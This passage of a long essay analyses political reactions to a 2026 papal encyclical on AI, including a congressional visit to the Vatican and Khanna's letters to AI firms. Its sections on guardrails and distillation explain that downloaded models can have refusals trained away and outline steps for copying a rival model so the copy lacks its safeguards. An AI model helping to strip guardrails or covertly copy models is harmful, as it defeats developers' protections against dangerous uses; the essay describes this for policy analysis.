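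### Sacks and the danger of government power

The most serious objection from Trump's circle came from David Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's council of science advisers. National Catholic Reporter noted that he praised Leo for writing that AI must serve human dignity. But he asked on X what would stop governments from using AI to "censor, surveil, and control citizens" if they received sweeping power over it in the name of safety. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group that agrees with him, quotes him calling this "the real alignment problem".

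If Congress created an agency that had to approve every large AI model before its release, the agency would need to define harm. One administration might count false claims about vaccines as harm, and the next might count criticism of its own conduct in a war. Officials could hint to half a dozen chief executives that approval might take a while, without having to close a newspaper or arrest anybody. Hundreds of millions of people would then start getting slightly different answers without knowing why.

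This is plausible, because China already makes safety review and censorship part of the same process. Since 2023 it has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment. Nicol Turner Lee, who directs Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation and usually worries about discrimination by companies, raised a related fear in *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (Brookings, 2026). She said that if only the government oversees AI, it could use these tools to increase surveillance and identify people it doesn't consider part of American society.

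Leo replies that large companies already have this power. In paragraph 71 of the Vatican text, he writes that the highest level in the digital world "is not the State" but the large companies that control access, visibility and economic opportunity. Citizens would therefore still be controlled if governments left these companies alone. In the same paragraph he asks for independent checks, open algorithms and ways to appeal. He doesn't want the state to take over from the companies, and his complaint about a morality "determined by a few" would apply equally to a government ministry. In paragraph 69 he recalls the Church's view that "neither the individual nor the family should be subsumed by the State".

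That is a good reply, but Leo also writes in paragraph 80 that a just digital order "combats hate and misinformation", without saying who decides what counts as either. The power to decide that is the kind Sacks fears. His warning is a strong argument against letting officials approve a model's answers, but a weak one against making a bank tell a customer why its software rejected her, because a law could require that explanation without giving the government any new control over speech.

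Sacks invests in technology companies, so his argument needs careful checking, but it still deserves consideration. He also got some of what he wanted. By early June, after the postponement in May, Trump had signed an AI order that only asked companies to let the government test certain powerful models before release. Elham Tabassi, who directs Brookings' AI initiative, said the arrangement was voluntary and so had no "teeth" to stop a release.

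Granado saw the order as a turning point for the administration, but the Pope deserves little credit for it. The administration had planned an order before the encyclical came out, reportedly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found thousands of possible security flaws in major companies' software.

### Thiel, China and the Nobel laureates

Peter Thiel objected more rudely. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado on 30 June, he said that Leo was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists", and the audience laughed. As McLellan reported, Thiel reasoned that the encyclical might influence American policymakers but was unlikely to influence China's leaders, so it would slow only the American side of the race.

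Apart from the insult, the objection raises a real problem. American politicians answer to voters who can read the Pope's letter and complain, while Xi Jinping does not. In *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*, Bär describes the broader form of Thiel's worry, which is that democracies restrain themselves while authoritarian states carry on. If a government that jails its critics controls the leading AI system as a result, the restraint will have harmed human dignity.

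McLellan's interviewees mostly responded to Thiel's manner, and their replies don't show that China would slow down if America did. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian at Villanova University, heard in Thiel's remarks the mentality of a war in which "whoever is not working with us is working for the enemy". Daniel Rober thought the remarks "seemed designed more to provoke than engage". Thiel made such criticism easy in a 13 July essay for the religious journal First Things, where he seemed to cast Pope Francis as a possible Antichrist figure.

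A better reply is that much of what Leo wants has little to do with the race with China. China gains nothing when an American bank has to explain its loan refusals, or when an American teenager spends less time with a chatbot. The Washington Examiner commentary makes a conservative version of this argument, presenting the encyclical as an alternative to the Chinese Communist Party's way of governing technology. Some of Leo's rules might even help the United States if the contest is partly about which society people would want to live in.

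Where Leo does want developers to slow down, Thiel's objection can only be met if both the United States and China slow down. Xi has called for global governance of AI, but influential Catholic observers disagree about whether China means it, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*.

In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates tried to fill this gap, using the encyclical as a starting point. They met for two days of closed discussions at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, and signed a declaration in Rome on 16 July. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) counts 30 laureates, around 20 leading AI researchers and several former heads of state among some 200 participants. Mares reports in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'* that the laureates called the encyclical "a giant step forward" in preventing AI-driven nuclear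 war.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) insists that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Mares describes this as banning AI from launch systems, but the word "reckless" leaves room for uses that a government considers careful. For example, a general might reasonably want software to help distinguish a missile from a flock of birds.

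The signatories went further than Leo on AI itself. They want no organization to begin "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt it. They also ask for a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI, with shared ways to verify compliance. They want developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable when the models break them, though a company could limit its liability by publishing very modest principles.

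A coordinated slowdown answers Thiel's objection in theory, because neither side falls behind, but it depends on inspections that nobody has yet made work for AI. No government has to follow the declaration, and the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* acknowledges that realist thinkers see no role for religious actors in international relations. Still, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was only a statement, without inspections, but it shows that Beijing will sometimes accept a limit on AI in principle when it shares the danger.

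### Tabassi, CSIS and the distance from a letter to a law

Tabassi doubted that the encyclical would be "a driver for any sort of legislation", though she did not object to the Pope's aims. Before joining Brookings, she had led work on the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, so she knew how much detail a workable rule needs. A law based on Leo's demand for accountability would have to specify which systems it covers, what tests they must pass, who pays for the tests and how large the fines are. The encyclical specifies none of this, and Tabassi called it "aspirational".

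She did think that it could change the terms of the discussion. American debate about AI was mostly about winning the race, she said, and she hoped people would now ask what the technology would do for them. *Rerum Novarum* reached American law in roughly this way. John Ryan, a priest from Minnesota, based his 1906 book *A Living Wage* partly on Leo XIII's argument that wages should support a family. He then helped Minnesota pass a minimum wage law for women and children in 1913. The tedious work of turning the principle into a legal minimum wage took 22 years, which is probably too slow for AI policy.

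In the CSIS commentary, the defence scholar Benjamin Jensen was more enthusiastic about what the Pope had done. He argued that Washington had failed to connect AI with larger human questions because the debate was dominated by defence strategists, technology executives and foundations worried about a rogue superintelligence. He thought this distracted Congress from biased algorithms, stolen intellectual property and lost jobs.

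Jensen also suggested that Congress pay non-profits to develop tests of AI in high-stakes uses, and speed up the tracing of minerals in AI hardware, since some come from forced or dangerous labour. Leo describes such labour as a new form of slavery, and Jensen thought both parties could support action against it, partly because it would put pressure on Chinese suppliers. Jensen also wanted to rebuild institutions that fight misinformation, including an independent body to flag false claims in films, much as the film industry already rates them for age. These proposals are more practical than anything in the encyclical, although Sacks's objection would apply to the last one.

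I don't think "outmaneuvered", the word in Jensen's title, is quite fair to Washington.

Unlike a pope publishing an encyclical on human dignity, a senator who wants to pass a law usually needs the votes of 59 others. Jensen's dismissal of catastrophic risk as science fiction also fits badly with the events of that summer. The laureates who praised the encyclical were worried about AI that improves itself, and Trump issued his order after a model had found dangerous flaws in real software. Congress can worry about both these dangers and unfair loan decisions.

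### Whether lawmakers should take ethical advice from a pope

All of these people assumed that American lawmakers might listen to Leo. Whether they should is a harder question, since most of their constituents don't share his religion. It is a question of political ethics rather than constitutional law. The Constitution forbids Congress to establish a religion, but in *Harris v. McRae* (1980) the Supreme Court held that a statute doesn't do so merely because it happens to agree with a church's teaching.

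The Church is worth listening to partly because it has thought about human worth for a very long time, and systematically about work and technology since 1891. Few legislators have time to ask what people are for, and few technology companies are good at asking it without offering their own product as the answer. The Pope also has no shares to sell or campaign to fund, and people in both parties will talk to him. Brian Schmidt, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, said that the Vatican could bring together a group in Castel Gandolfo that arguably nobody else could. He added that while he might reach a million people, the Pope could reach two billion.

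Each of these advantages has a weakness. Long reflection doesn't guarantee good answers. In the 1450s Pope Nicholas V authorized the Portuguese king to enslave non-Christians, and Turner Lee, who admires Leo, pointed out that Leo's apology for slavery came after the damage was done. The distance from business looked smaller once Olah, Anthropic's co-founder, was on stage at the launch. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots*, otherwise friendly to Leo, called Olah's part in it "a fundamentally hollow gesture". Leo also has no special technical knowledge, and he admits in paragraph 98 that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

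American voters didn't elect Pope Leo and can't remove him, and he is the head of a foreign state. In 1960, John F. Kennedy felt obliged to promise that no Catholic prelate would tell him how to act as President. It would have been risky for Kennedy to say, as Vance does, that a politician should weigh what a pope says without having to obey it.

The doctrine is also more contested than it looks when politicians quote only the passages on AI. The Vatican uses the same idea of human dignity to oppose abortion, surrogacy and assisted suicide, and in paragraph 81 Leo makes the treatment of migrants a "litmus test" for social justice. A Democrat who cites the doctrine against an algorithm should expect a Republican to ask about the unborn, and a Republican who cites it should expect a question about migrants. Neither has to accept all of it, but if they choose only the parts they like, they are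 relying mostly on their own reasons rather than the Pope's authority.

The philosopher John Rawls thought that lawmakers should be able to give such reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he observed that free people will always disagree about religion and the good life, and that their disagreement doesn't mean some of them are stupid or wicked. Since the state's laws bind them all, he argued, lawmakers and judges owe citizens reasons they could reasonably accept whatever their faith when basic rights and justice are at stake. This requirement, which he called public reason, doesn't restrict what bishops say in church or what scholars write in journals.

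Rawls later relaxed the rule to let politicians bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, as long as they offered sufficient public reasons "in due course". He said Catholic ideas of the common good and solidarity were acceptable when people expressed them in political terms.

Much of *Magnifica Humanitas* passes this test easily. A senator might support a right to appeal against an automated loan refusal because she believes God made every applicant in his image. She can also argue that nobody should lose an important opportunity through a decision that no one will explain, and an atheist can accept that. Leo's view of work is harder to translate, because not everybody thinks a good life needs a job. But Rawls thought that people without a chance of meaningful work tend to lose their self-respect and sense of belonging to society, so a public argument is available. The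 claim in paragraph 128 that grace is the true way beyond human limits has no such translation and should not be the basis of a statute.

Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Protestant philosopher, objected that Rawls's rule is unfair to believers. Many of them think their faith should shape their whole lives, including their politics, so they would have to become someone else to put it aside when they argue about justice. Secular citizens face no similar burden. He also doubted that citizens share enough reasons to settle real disputes. People who agree about equality still disagree about abortion, and they will disagree about whether to tax automation.

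Jürgen Habermas, a secular German philosopher, tried to divide the burden of translating religious arguments more evenly. He wanted religious citizens to be free to use their own language in public debate, and only officials in parliaments, courts and ministries to be required to give reasons accessible to everyone. He thought secular citizens should help with the translation, because religious traditions may contain insights that secular ones lack. Some secular citizens seem willing. Fauria (2026), in *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel*, reported on young atheists who were enthusiastic about the letter. But Baker (2026), in *Pope Leo's First Encyclical Is a Game Changer*, observed that secular readers will tend to set aside its theology. That can weaken Leo's case for equal worth, which rests on God, and philosophers still disagree about what other foundation could support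 it.

Leo's description of the Church's role is closest to Habermas's. In paragraph 18 he worries that people will see Catholic social doctrine as "undue interference" or as a code of ethics "imposed from above", and he recognizes "the distinction between ecclesial and political communities". In paragraph 19 he quotes Francis's view that nobody can demand that religion stay entirely private. So he claims a right to speak in the debate and leaves the decision to politicians. His idea of political autonomy is narrower than a secular legislator's, though, because the Second Vatican Council document he cites, *Gaudium et Spes*, rejects any autonomy that would let people use created things without reference to God.

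Wolterstorff seems right that believers may vote for a law for religious reasons, and Rawls seems right that they also owe other citizens reasons that aren't religious. A member of Congress can fairly take ethical advice from a pope if she would defend the resulting bill to a Hindu or an atheist constituent without mentioning the pope, though she should also be ready to reject his advice.

None of these philosophers fully solves the problem of access. People in Washington listen to Leo partly because he has good arguments and partly because he is the Pope. A Quaker meeting or a humanist society with equally good arguments won't attract a congressional delegation. Members of Congress could address this by inviting such groups to testify at hearings.

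## The August 2026 visit to the Vatican

The delegation that went to Rome in August 2026 was travelling for more than the encyclical. Ro Khanna's office listed stops in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, but its account of the trip included no dates or meetings for Germany or Britain. Detailed public information is available only for the Vatican stop.

### The members and the date

Khanna's office didn't name the colleagues who travelled with him. Andersen identified Dan Newhouse as the Republican co-leader but didn't name the other six members. A 25 August item from the House Select Committee on China (2026) lists Newhouse as a member. Newhouse had less to fear from the White House than most Republicans. He had voted to impeach Trump in 2021, and he wasn't running for re-election in 2026.

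Raja Krishnamoorthi visited the Pope that week and gave him a Cubs jersey. He may have been one of the six, since he was the committee's first senior Democrat, but his office's account of the visit mentioned neither the delegation nor AI.

Andersen put the delegation in the Vatican on Thursday 13 August, but Krishnamoorthi's account suggests that he met the Pope on Wednesday 12 August. The general audience took place that Wednesday at ten in the morning in St Peter's Basilica, according to the Holy See Press Office's *General Audience, 12.08.2026* (2026). Krishnamoorthi recalled that when he handed over the jersey, the Pope "immediately reminded" him that the Chicago White Sox had lost the night before, on Pope Leo Day at their own stadium. Associated Press' *Reds rally past White Sox to spoil pope hat giveaway night* (2026) confirms that they lost 5–4 to Cincinnati in ten innings on Tuesday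 11 August. They beat Cincinnati 5–0 on the 12th, as the league's video *Luis Castillo strikes out 10 in White Sox win* (2026) shows, so the Pope's remark would not fit a meeting on Thursday.

Khanna's office said the members attended the general audience, and the Vatican's calendar lists only one that week, on August 12. The baseball also points to August 12, but only as the date of Krishnamoorthi's conversation. Andersen probably gave the date as August 13 because Politico broke the story that day.

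### Khanna's exchange with the Pope

Leo didn't mention AI at the audience. His talk that morning, part of a series on the documents of the Second Vatican Council, was about the liturgical year, the Church's cycle of feasts. In English he greeted pilgrims, "particularly the groups from Malta and Zimbabwe", but didn't mention American legislators. He came closest to discussing technology when he said that "a solely virtual presence" can't replace gathering for Mass on Sunday. He also urged everyone to make it possible for people who can't take Sundays off work to attend Mass.

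Khanna also spoke with the Pope separately from the talk. According to his office, he discussed *Magnifica Humanitas* and praised Leo's calls for protecting human dignity. The office did not report what Leo replied, how long they spoke, or whether the other members joined in.

It described the trip as one made "for a meeting with Pope Leo XIV", and a few lines later placed the delegation at the general audience. Both descriptions can be true if Khanna was one of the guests the Pope spoke to afterwards. *LA pilgrims' encounter with pope brings together California history, Christian unity* (Kay, 2026) describes Catholics from Los Angeles for whom a brief encounter like this was the high point of their pilgrimage. Khanna's encounter was probably similar, but with a more political subject.

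Khanna (2026) used more impressive wording in his 13 August letter to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, where he wrote of meeting the Pope, "as well as senior Vatican leaders", to discuss the responsible and transparent governance of AI. That is a fair description of the talks with officials, but a reader could easily think Leo took part in them, when the contact with him was a few words after an audience. IANS, an Indian news agency, and National Catholic Reporter's *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* both later described a meeting with the Pope.

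Neither Khanna nor the Holy See Press Office reported any advice from Leo. He may have given some, but Khanna would have had a strong reason to quote it, since he was about to invoke the Pope's authority with eight chief executives. The only remark from Leo that day that either congressman's office published was the one about the White Sox, which Krishnamoorthi quoted. Leo had already published his advice on AI in the encyclical.

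### Monsignor Pacho and Father Benanti

The longer conversations were with two other priests. Daniel Pacho, a German, was born in Frankfurt in 1974 and became a priest of the diocese of Fulda in 2000. He joined the Holy See's diplomatic service ten years later and served in Benin and Tanzania before moving to the Secretariat of State in 2018. Pope Francis promoted him to under-secretary in January 2023, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 10.01.2023* (2023).

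Pacho runs the multilateral sector, which handles international organizations and treaties among many countries. When Francis created the post, the Catholic Herald reported that a second under-secretary would continue to handle relations with individual states. Pacho was therefore a more natural person to ask about an international agreement on AI than about the Holy See's own dealings with Beijing.

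Khanna's office said members also met "a leading AI expert" but didn't name the person. The expert is almost certainly Father Paolo Benanti, whom Khanna named alongside Pacho in the letter to Zuckerberg. Khanna called Benanti a senior Vatican leader, which overstates his role, since he advises the Vatican but doesn't govern any part of it.

Benanti is an exceptionally well-qualified adviser, though. He is a Franciscan friar, born in Rome in 1973, who teaches at LUISS, a private university there. According to the University of Notre Dame's *RISE AI Conference*, he wrote his doctoral thesis on the cyborg and the human body in a "posthuman" age, and finished it in 2012, when few theologians were working on such topics. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed him to an advisory body of 38 experts on governing AI, according to the Pontifical Gregorian University's *Appointments UN Advisory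 Body on Artificial Intelligence*. A Religion News Service profile described him as a consultant to the Pontifical Academy for Life, the body behind the Rome Call, and as head of an Italian government commission on protecting journalism from disinformation. He also helped Pope Francis with the technical terms.

Benanti is one of the few people who could talk to a congressional committee about both training data and the soul. He has advised the Italian government and the UN as well as the Vatican, and Khanna's office gave only the topics of the conversation, so whatever he told the members can't be assumed to be the Pope's view.

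### Religious freedom and concentrated power

The members and Pacho discussed religious freedom in China, "values-based foreign policies", and the Pope's leadership on preserving humanity and preventing the concentration of power as technology develops.

The first was a current concern for the committee. In October 2025, Chinese authorities detained Ezra Jin, the founder of one of China's largest independent Protestant churches, and nearly 30 other pastors. He was back with his family on 3 July 2026, after 266 days in prison, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Press Releases* (2026). The delegation reached Rome less than six weeks later.

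The committee's members usually campaign in public by naming prisoners, publishing letters and holding hearings. The Holy See also wants religious freedom in China, but it negotiates quietly because it has Catholics there to look after and bishops to appoint. In 2018 it reached an agreement with Beijing on choosing bishops, and neither side has published the text. Critics say the agreement makes popes reluctant to criticize China and gets little in return. In 2023, for example, Beijing moved a bishop to Shanghai without Rome's consent, and Pope Francis accepted the move three months later. Defenders say Chinese Catholics had been split for decades between bishops loyal to Rome and bishops chosen by the state, and that an imperfect agreement is better than leaving them permanently divided.

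A diplomat can tell a congressman which kinds of public pressure help a prisoner and which make things worse, and a congressman can raise cases that the diplomat can't. Whether the House members discussed any of this with Pacho is unknown.

The members could agree with Pacho about concentrated power while worrying about different people holding it. Andersen reported that the talks covered the risk of a few technology billionaires controlling algorithms and data, which is Khanna's usual theme. A member more concerned with Beijing would think first of a ruling party controlling them, and Leo objects to control by either group.

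### Guardrails and data centres

The members and the AI expert discussed safety guardrails, data centres and model distillation. Guardrails are measures that stop an AI model from helping with something harmful. A developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds separate software that screens questions and answers, and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. The screening and account closures work only while the model runs on the developer's computers. If the developer lets people download the model, they can run it without the screening and can usually remove the refusals with some further training.

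Data centres are the buildings full of chips where companies train and run their AI models. On 6 August, before arriving in Rome, Khanna introduced a "Data Center Bill of Rights", a resolution calling for a ban on data centres in residential areas and within 2,500 feet (about 760 metres) of homes, schools and hospitals, according to his office's *Press Releases* (2026). He wanted to give local communities more say over data centres, which is close to what Leo means by subsidiarity. The resolution is harder to reconcile with Khanna's committee work, because if the United States is competing with China over computing power, every site that a town turns down makes the competition a little harder.

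### Model distillation

Distillation means training one AI model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next word. Suppose the teacher reads "Tomorrow we expect" and gives "rain" 70 per cent, "snow" 25 and "sun" 5, while the student gives them 40, 20 and 40. The engineers measure the mismatch with a formula called cross-entropy:

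−Σ p(w) ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w, q(w) is the student's, and Σ means adding up over all the words. In this example, the mismatch starts at about 1.09. Training adjusts the student's internal values to reduce it, and it reaches its minimum, about 0.75, when the student's probabilities exactly match the teacher's. The student has then learned both that rain is likely and that the teacher gives snow a much higher probability than sun, which a single correct answer would not show.

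A company copying a rival's model usually can't see those probabilities, only the text that the rival's service sends back. It can still get a long way:

1. It starts with a reasonably good model of its own, often one that somebody else has released for free.
2. It writes several hundred thousand questions in the areas where it wants to improve, such as mathematics or programming.
3. It sends them to the rival's model and saves the answers, including any working that the model shows.
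4. It throws out the bad answers. Computers can check a sum or run a program, so much of this is automatic.
5. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers word by word, tests the result, and writes more questions wherever the model is still weak.

This is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the research, the failed experiments and the large training runs. If the copier collects 500,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), those billion tokens cost $15,000 at an illustrative price of $15 per million. Training the student costs more than that, but still a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model can cost.

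Distillation is a legitimate technique, and companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, faster ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own large model, R1. The dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission. OpenAI said at the time that it had signs that DeepSeek had done this with its models, and in April 2025 the House China committee concluded that DeepSeek very probably had. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

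The committee cares about distillation partly because it weakens American export controls on chips. The controls are meant to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, on the theory that a company without them can't train a leading model. Through distillation, a company can get some of the benefit of a training run that took place on American chips in an American data centre. It still needs chips to train its own model, and many more if millions of people are going to use it.

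A copied model can also lack the original's guardrails. If the copier asks the original only about mathematics and code, the training data will contain no refusals to help with a nerve agent, so the copy learns those subjects without learning to refuse. The copier could add its own guardrails, but the US government cannot force it to.

By the encyclical's standards, distillation looks more mixed. Leo counts algorithms and data among the goods that owners should share, and a cheap copy of an expensive model spreads its benefits. A clinic in Tanzania that can't afford the best American model might be able to run a distilled one on its own machine. It is also slightly awkward for American companies to complain, because they trained their models on the writing of millions of people, mostly without asking. The best reply is that sharing differs from secret copying, because a developer that shares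 a model on purpose can test it first and leave the refusals in.

### Competition with China and the encyclical

The committee exists to help the United States compete with China, while Leo wants the competition to stop. He says disarming AI includes freeing it from a mentality of "armed" competition, which he finds in the economy as well as the military, in a passage quoted in PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*. Global Sisters Report's *Pope Leo calls to 'disarm' AI in major document* summarizes his target as the pursuit of geopolitical and commercial dominance.

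Ten weeks before the visit, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies based outside mainland China. "Winning the AI race against China requires commonsense export controls", he said in a statement published by the House Select Committee on China (2026). He also promoted his own bill to "secure America's technology edge". These statements clearly express the attitude that Leo wants people to give up.

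A committee member who admired the encyclical could still make a good case for supporting both. Leo objects to dominance as a goal, and a country can try to stop another from dominating without wanting to dominate. Much of what the committee condemns in China, including forced labour, the imprisonment of pastors and mass surveillance, violates human dignity as Leo defines it, so refusing to sell Beijing the best chips might protect people.

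Rivals can also make agreements. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and allow inspections on each other's soil, while still competing over nearly everything else. Many historians think the American deployment of new missiles in Europe a few years earlier helped bring about the deal. On this view, export controls give Washington something to trade. Khanna has himself combined competition with dialogue. In September 2025 he went to Beijing with the first House delegation to visit China since 2019 and met the premier, Li Qiang, and the defence minister, Dong Jun. The title of the Irish Times article *'We're still talking past each other'* (2025) suggests that the two sides made little progress.

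The opposing case is that the committee's view of China rules out the only peaceful way to end the race. In a statement posted that autumn, the House Select Committee on China (2026) warned against working with the Chinese Communist Party "to handcuff American companies", arguing that China is expanding its nuclear arsenal while refusing arms control talks and that the party "refuses to honor its agreements". If the party would break any agreement, no AI treaty is worth signing, and the race can end only when somebody wins. A committee that believes this can admire what Leo says about dignity and work but has to reject what he says about dominance.

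Good American intentions don't help much either, because Chinese leaders can't see them. If those leaders lose access to advanced chips, they will reasonably conclude that the United States wants to stay ahead, and will spend more on making their own chips. American legislators will then cite that spending as proof that China is racing. Each government can sincerely believe that it is only defending itself, and the result is still the armed competition that Leo describes.

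Governments negotiate arms control mostly with countries they don't trust, which is why the 1987 treaty had inspectors. A record of broken promises is a reason to demand inspections, but the opposing case goes too far in treating it as enough reason to refuse talks. That would be true only if inspections couldn't work, and nobody yet knows whether they can work for AI. The committee's distrust therefore doesn't have to conflict with the encyclical. Its chairman's talk of winning does conflict with it, unless he would accept a verified agreement that left the United States no further ahead than before.

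Khanna can probably hold both positions consistently, but he would have to say when he'd be willing to stop competing. Distillation is a fair test of where competition becomes a bid for dominance. Closing 24,000 fraudulent accounts protects a company's work and its guardrails, and the encyclical doesn't forbid it. Pressing the clinic in Tanzania to give up a safe, cheap model because a Chinese company made it would be a bid for dominance, and Leo would be right to object.

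## Khanna's letters to eight companies and the planned tax on AI agents

Ro Khanna dated his letter to Mark Zuckerberg 13 August 2026, the day after the general audience. Eight days later, his office announced that he had written to the heads of eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. The letter to Zuckerberg set out two principles from the encyclical, human dignity and equality, and warned about transhumanism. Khanna asked three questions and requested answers by 1 September, but did not issue a subpoena. He signed as ranking member, his title on the House China committee, though he didn't mention China.

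### A human decision-maker

Khanna writes that human dignity requires technology to serve people, and that any decision affecting someone's life must have "a responsible human agent as decision-maker". He lists health care, finance, access to public services, employment and individual freedom as areas where this applies.

In most cases, Leo asks for less than Khanna does in his letter. Leo insists that a person make the decision only when it is lethal or irreversible, although McLellan summarizes the pope's position as "Responsibility cannot be delegated to machines". Under Leo's rules, a bank could let software refuse a loan if named people answered for the software and the applicant could appeal. Khanna's letter, taken literally, would require a loan officer to decide every application.

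A bank that gets 2,000 loan applications a day would need more than 60 full-time officers to spend 15 minutes on each. With ten officers, each application would get under two and a half minutes, and most officers would accept what the software recommends. Since 2018, European law has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to face serious decisions made solely by a machine. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A rule like Khanna's would need a similar test, or banks could satisfy it with a person who only clicks "approve".

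Khanna may not have meant it so literally. In his next sentence, which is milder, he accepts technological progress as long as "we do not abandon human responsibility for consequential decisions", a condition consistent with Leo's views. But Khanna's earlier statements suggest the stricter reading. In a Fox News op-ed adapted from a speech at Stanford in February, three months before the encyclical came out, Khanna (2026) listed seven principles for "democratic AI", beginning with keeping humans in the loop. He applied the first to America's 3.5 million truck drivers, who he said must stay in their trucks even as self-driving technology makes trucks safer and more efficient. Leo welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive work, so he might not agree about the trucks. On this point the letter seems to reflect Khanna's existing views more than the Pope's.

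### Shared benefits and control of data

Khanna uses "equality" to mean that people should share widely in what AI produces. In his view, AI should not cause mass unemployment or take from millions of people the "dignity, purpose, and economic security" of work, and it should not deepen the exclusion of minorities, poorer communities, or people without access to technology and education. A few companies or individuals should not control the algorithms and data, and everyone should have a meaningful stake in the prosperity and decision-making power that AI creates.

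In the encyclical, equality mainly means the equal worth of every person. Leo bases his argument for sharing AI's benefits on other principles, chiefly the universal destination of goods. Khanna has relabelled this argument but kept most of its substance, including Leo's view that a job gives people more than an income.

He also keeps the concern about concentrated control. At a discussion held by Brookings (2026), a speaker described two images of building in the encyclical, one "concentrating and homogenizing" and the other distributed, on a human scale and accountable to the people who built it. Khanna's call for a stake in decision-making power fits the second image. It was also a pointed request to make of Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta but owns a small minority of its shares.

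### The warning about becoming godlike

Khanna defines transhumanism as the belief that technology can free people from the fundamental limits of being human. He wants people to embrace "our mortality and imperfections" instead of "the illusion of becoming godlike". Su (2026) gives the Catholic reasoning behind this in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, which is that people have bodies, feelings, relationships and a conscience, and nobody can have these without being vulnerable.

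Khanna leaves out Leo's appeal to God's grace, so an atheist chief executive could agree with the whole passage. But he also omits the gratitude for medical technology that Cardinal Fernández expressed at the encyclical's launch. Google's parent company has funded Calico, a laboratory that researches ageing, since 2013. Calico's scientists could not tell from the letter whether a drug against dementia is a good use of technology or an attempt to become godlike.

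Khanna seems to have been thinking of particular people. *Rep. Ro Khanna shares why he thinks Democrats should nominate a progressive* (Inskeep, 2026), broadcast on the day he dated his letter, includes parts of an NPR interview in which he said that men like Peter Thiel and Elon Musk were seeking immortality and "think of themselves almost as demigods". Yet the eight recipients don't include Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, or any of Musk's companies, one of which makes the Grok AI models.

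### What Khanna left out

The letter does not mention weapons, where Leo sets his firmest limit on AI. Several of the eight companies sell AI or computing power to the US military, and Anthropic had been in court over its refusal to allow certain military uses. Khanna could have asked each company to list the uses that its military contracts forbid.

Khanna also doesn't ask any company to slow down or cooperate with its rivals, though Leo objects to "armed" competition between businesses as well as between armies. As a ranking member on a committee set up to compete with China, Khanna might find it hard to demand such restraint from American companies, at least without saying what he would demand of Chinese ones.

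The letters also leave out Leo's complaint that a few people determine the morality of AI. Khanna's phrase about decision-making power comes close, but he doesn't ask who writes the rules for a company's models or who outside the company could change them. That would have been a good question for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all train widely used models, but it would have made less sense for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips.

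On jobs, Khanna says only that AI should not lead to mass unemployment. He doesn't ask companies that automate to protect workers in a verifiable way, as Leo does. A company could dismiss 5,000 people and truthfully reply that it had not caused mass unemployment.

Khanna didn't ask the companies to agree with Leo on weapons, competition, values or jobs, where agreeing would have required them to give something up, though any two-page summary of a 40,000-word encyclical will leave things out.

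### The three questions, and one that could be checked

Khanna first asks which of the company's policies align with human dignity and equality. He then asks how its decisions about product design, employment, algorithmic accountability and access to AI reflect these principles. Finally, he asks whether the chief executive agrees with the Pope's emphasis on dignity and equality, and whether AI companies have a social responsibility to uphold them.

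A competent public relations office could quickly answer all of Khanna's questions. No chief executive will say he opposes human dignity, and a company can choose which policies to mention, including ones it adopted long before the encyclical. The second question covers the right subjects but doesn't require a number, a date or a document.

Anthropic had already more or less answered the last question. Catholic World Report's *Anthropic co-founder points to 3 ethical challenges of AI* (2026) quotes Chris Olah telling the launch audience that the questions raised by AI "are larger than the research community". Anthropic wouldn't have to mention its disagreement with the Pope about machine consciousness, because Khanna asks only about human dignity. Olah also admitted, in a line that Wagman quotes, that a lab's incentives can work against doing the right thing, so a company's description of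 its own good conduct is weak evidence until somebody checks it.

The press release made the letters sound tougher than the one to Zuckerberg is. In it, Khanna called on chief executives to answer for how they "will prevent mass unemployment", but his questions to Zuckerberg don't ask for that. A better question would be something like this:

> In each quarter since the start of 2023, how many people in the United States did you employ, hire and dismiss in clerical work, customer service and programming? How many of those you hired were under 26? How many people whose jobs you cut did you retrain for another job at your company, and how many of them still held that job a year later? Which executive vouches for these figures, and which outside auditor may inspect the payroll records?

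The company can't say it doesn't know, because it has to keep payroll records. It also doesn't have to decide whether AI caused each dismissal, a judgment that would make it easy to report a low number. Asking about young people's hiring matters because economists have found the clearest signs of trouble there. If the company promised to do better, Khanna could send the same question a year later and compare the answers.

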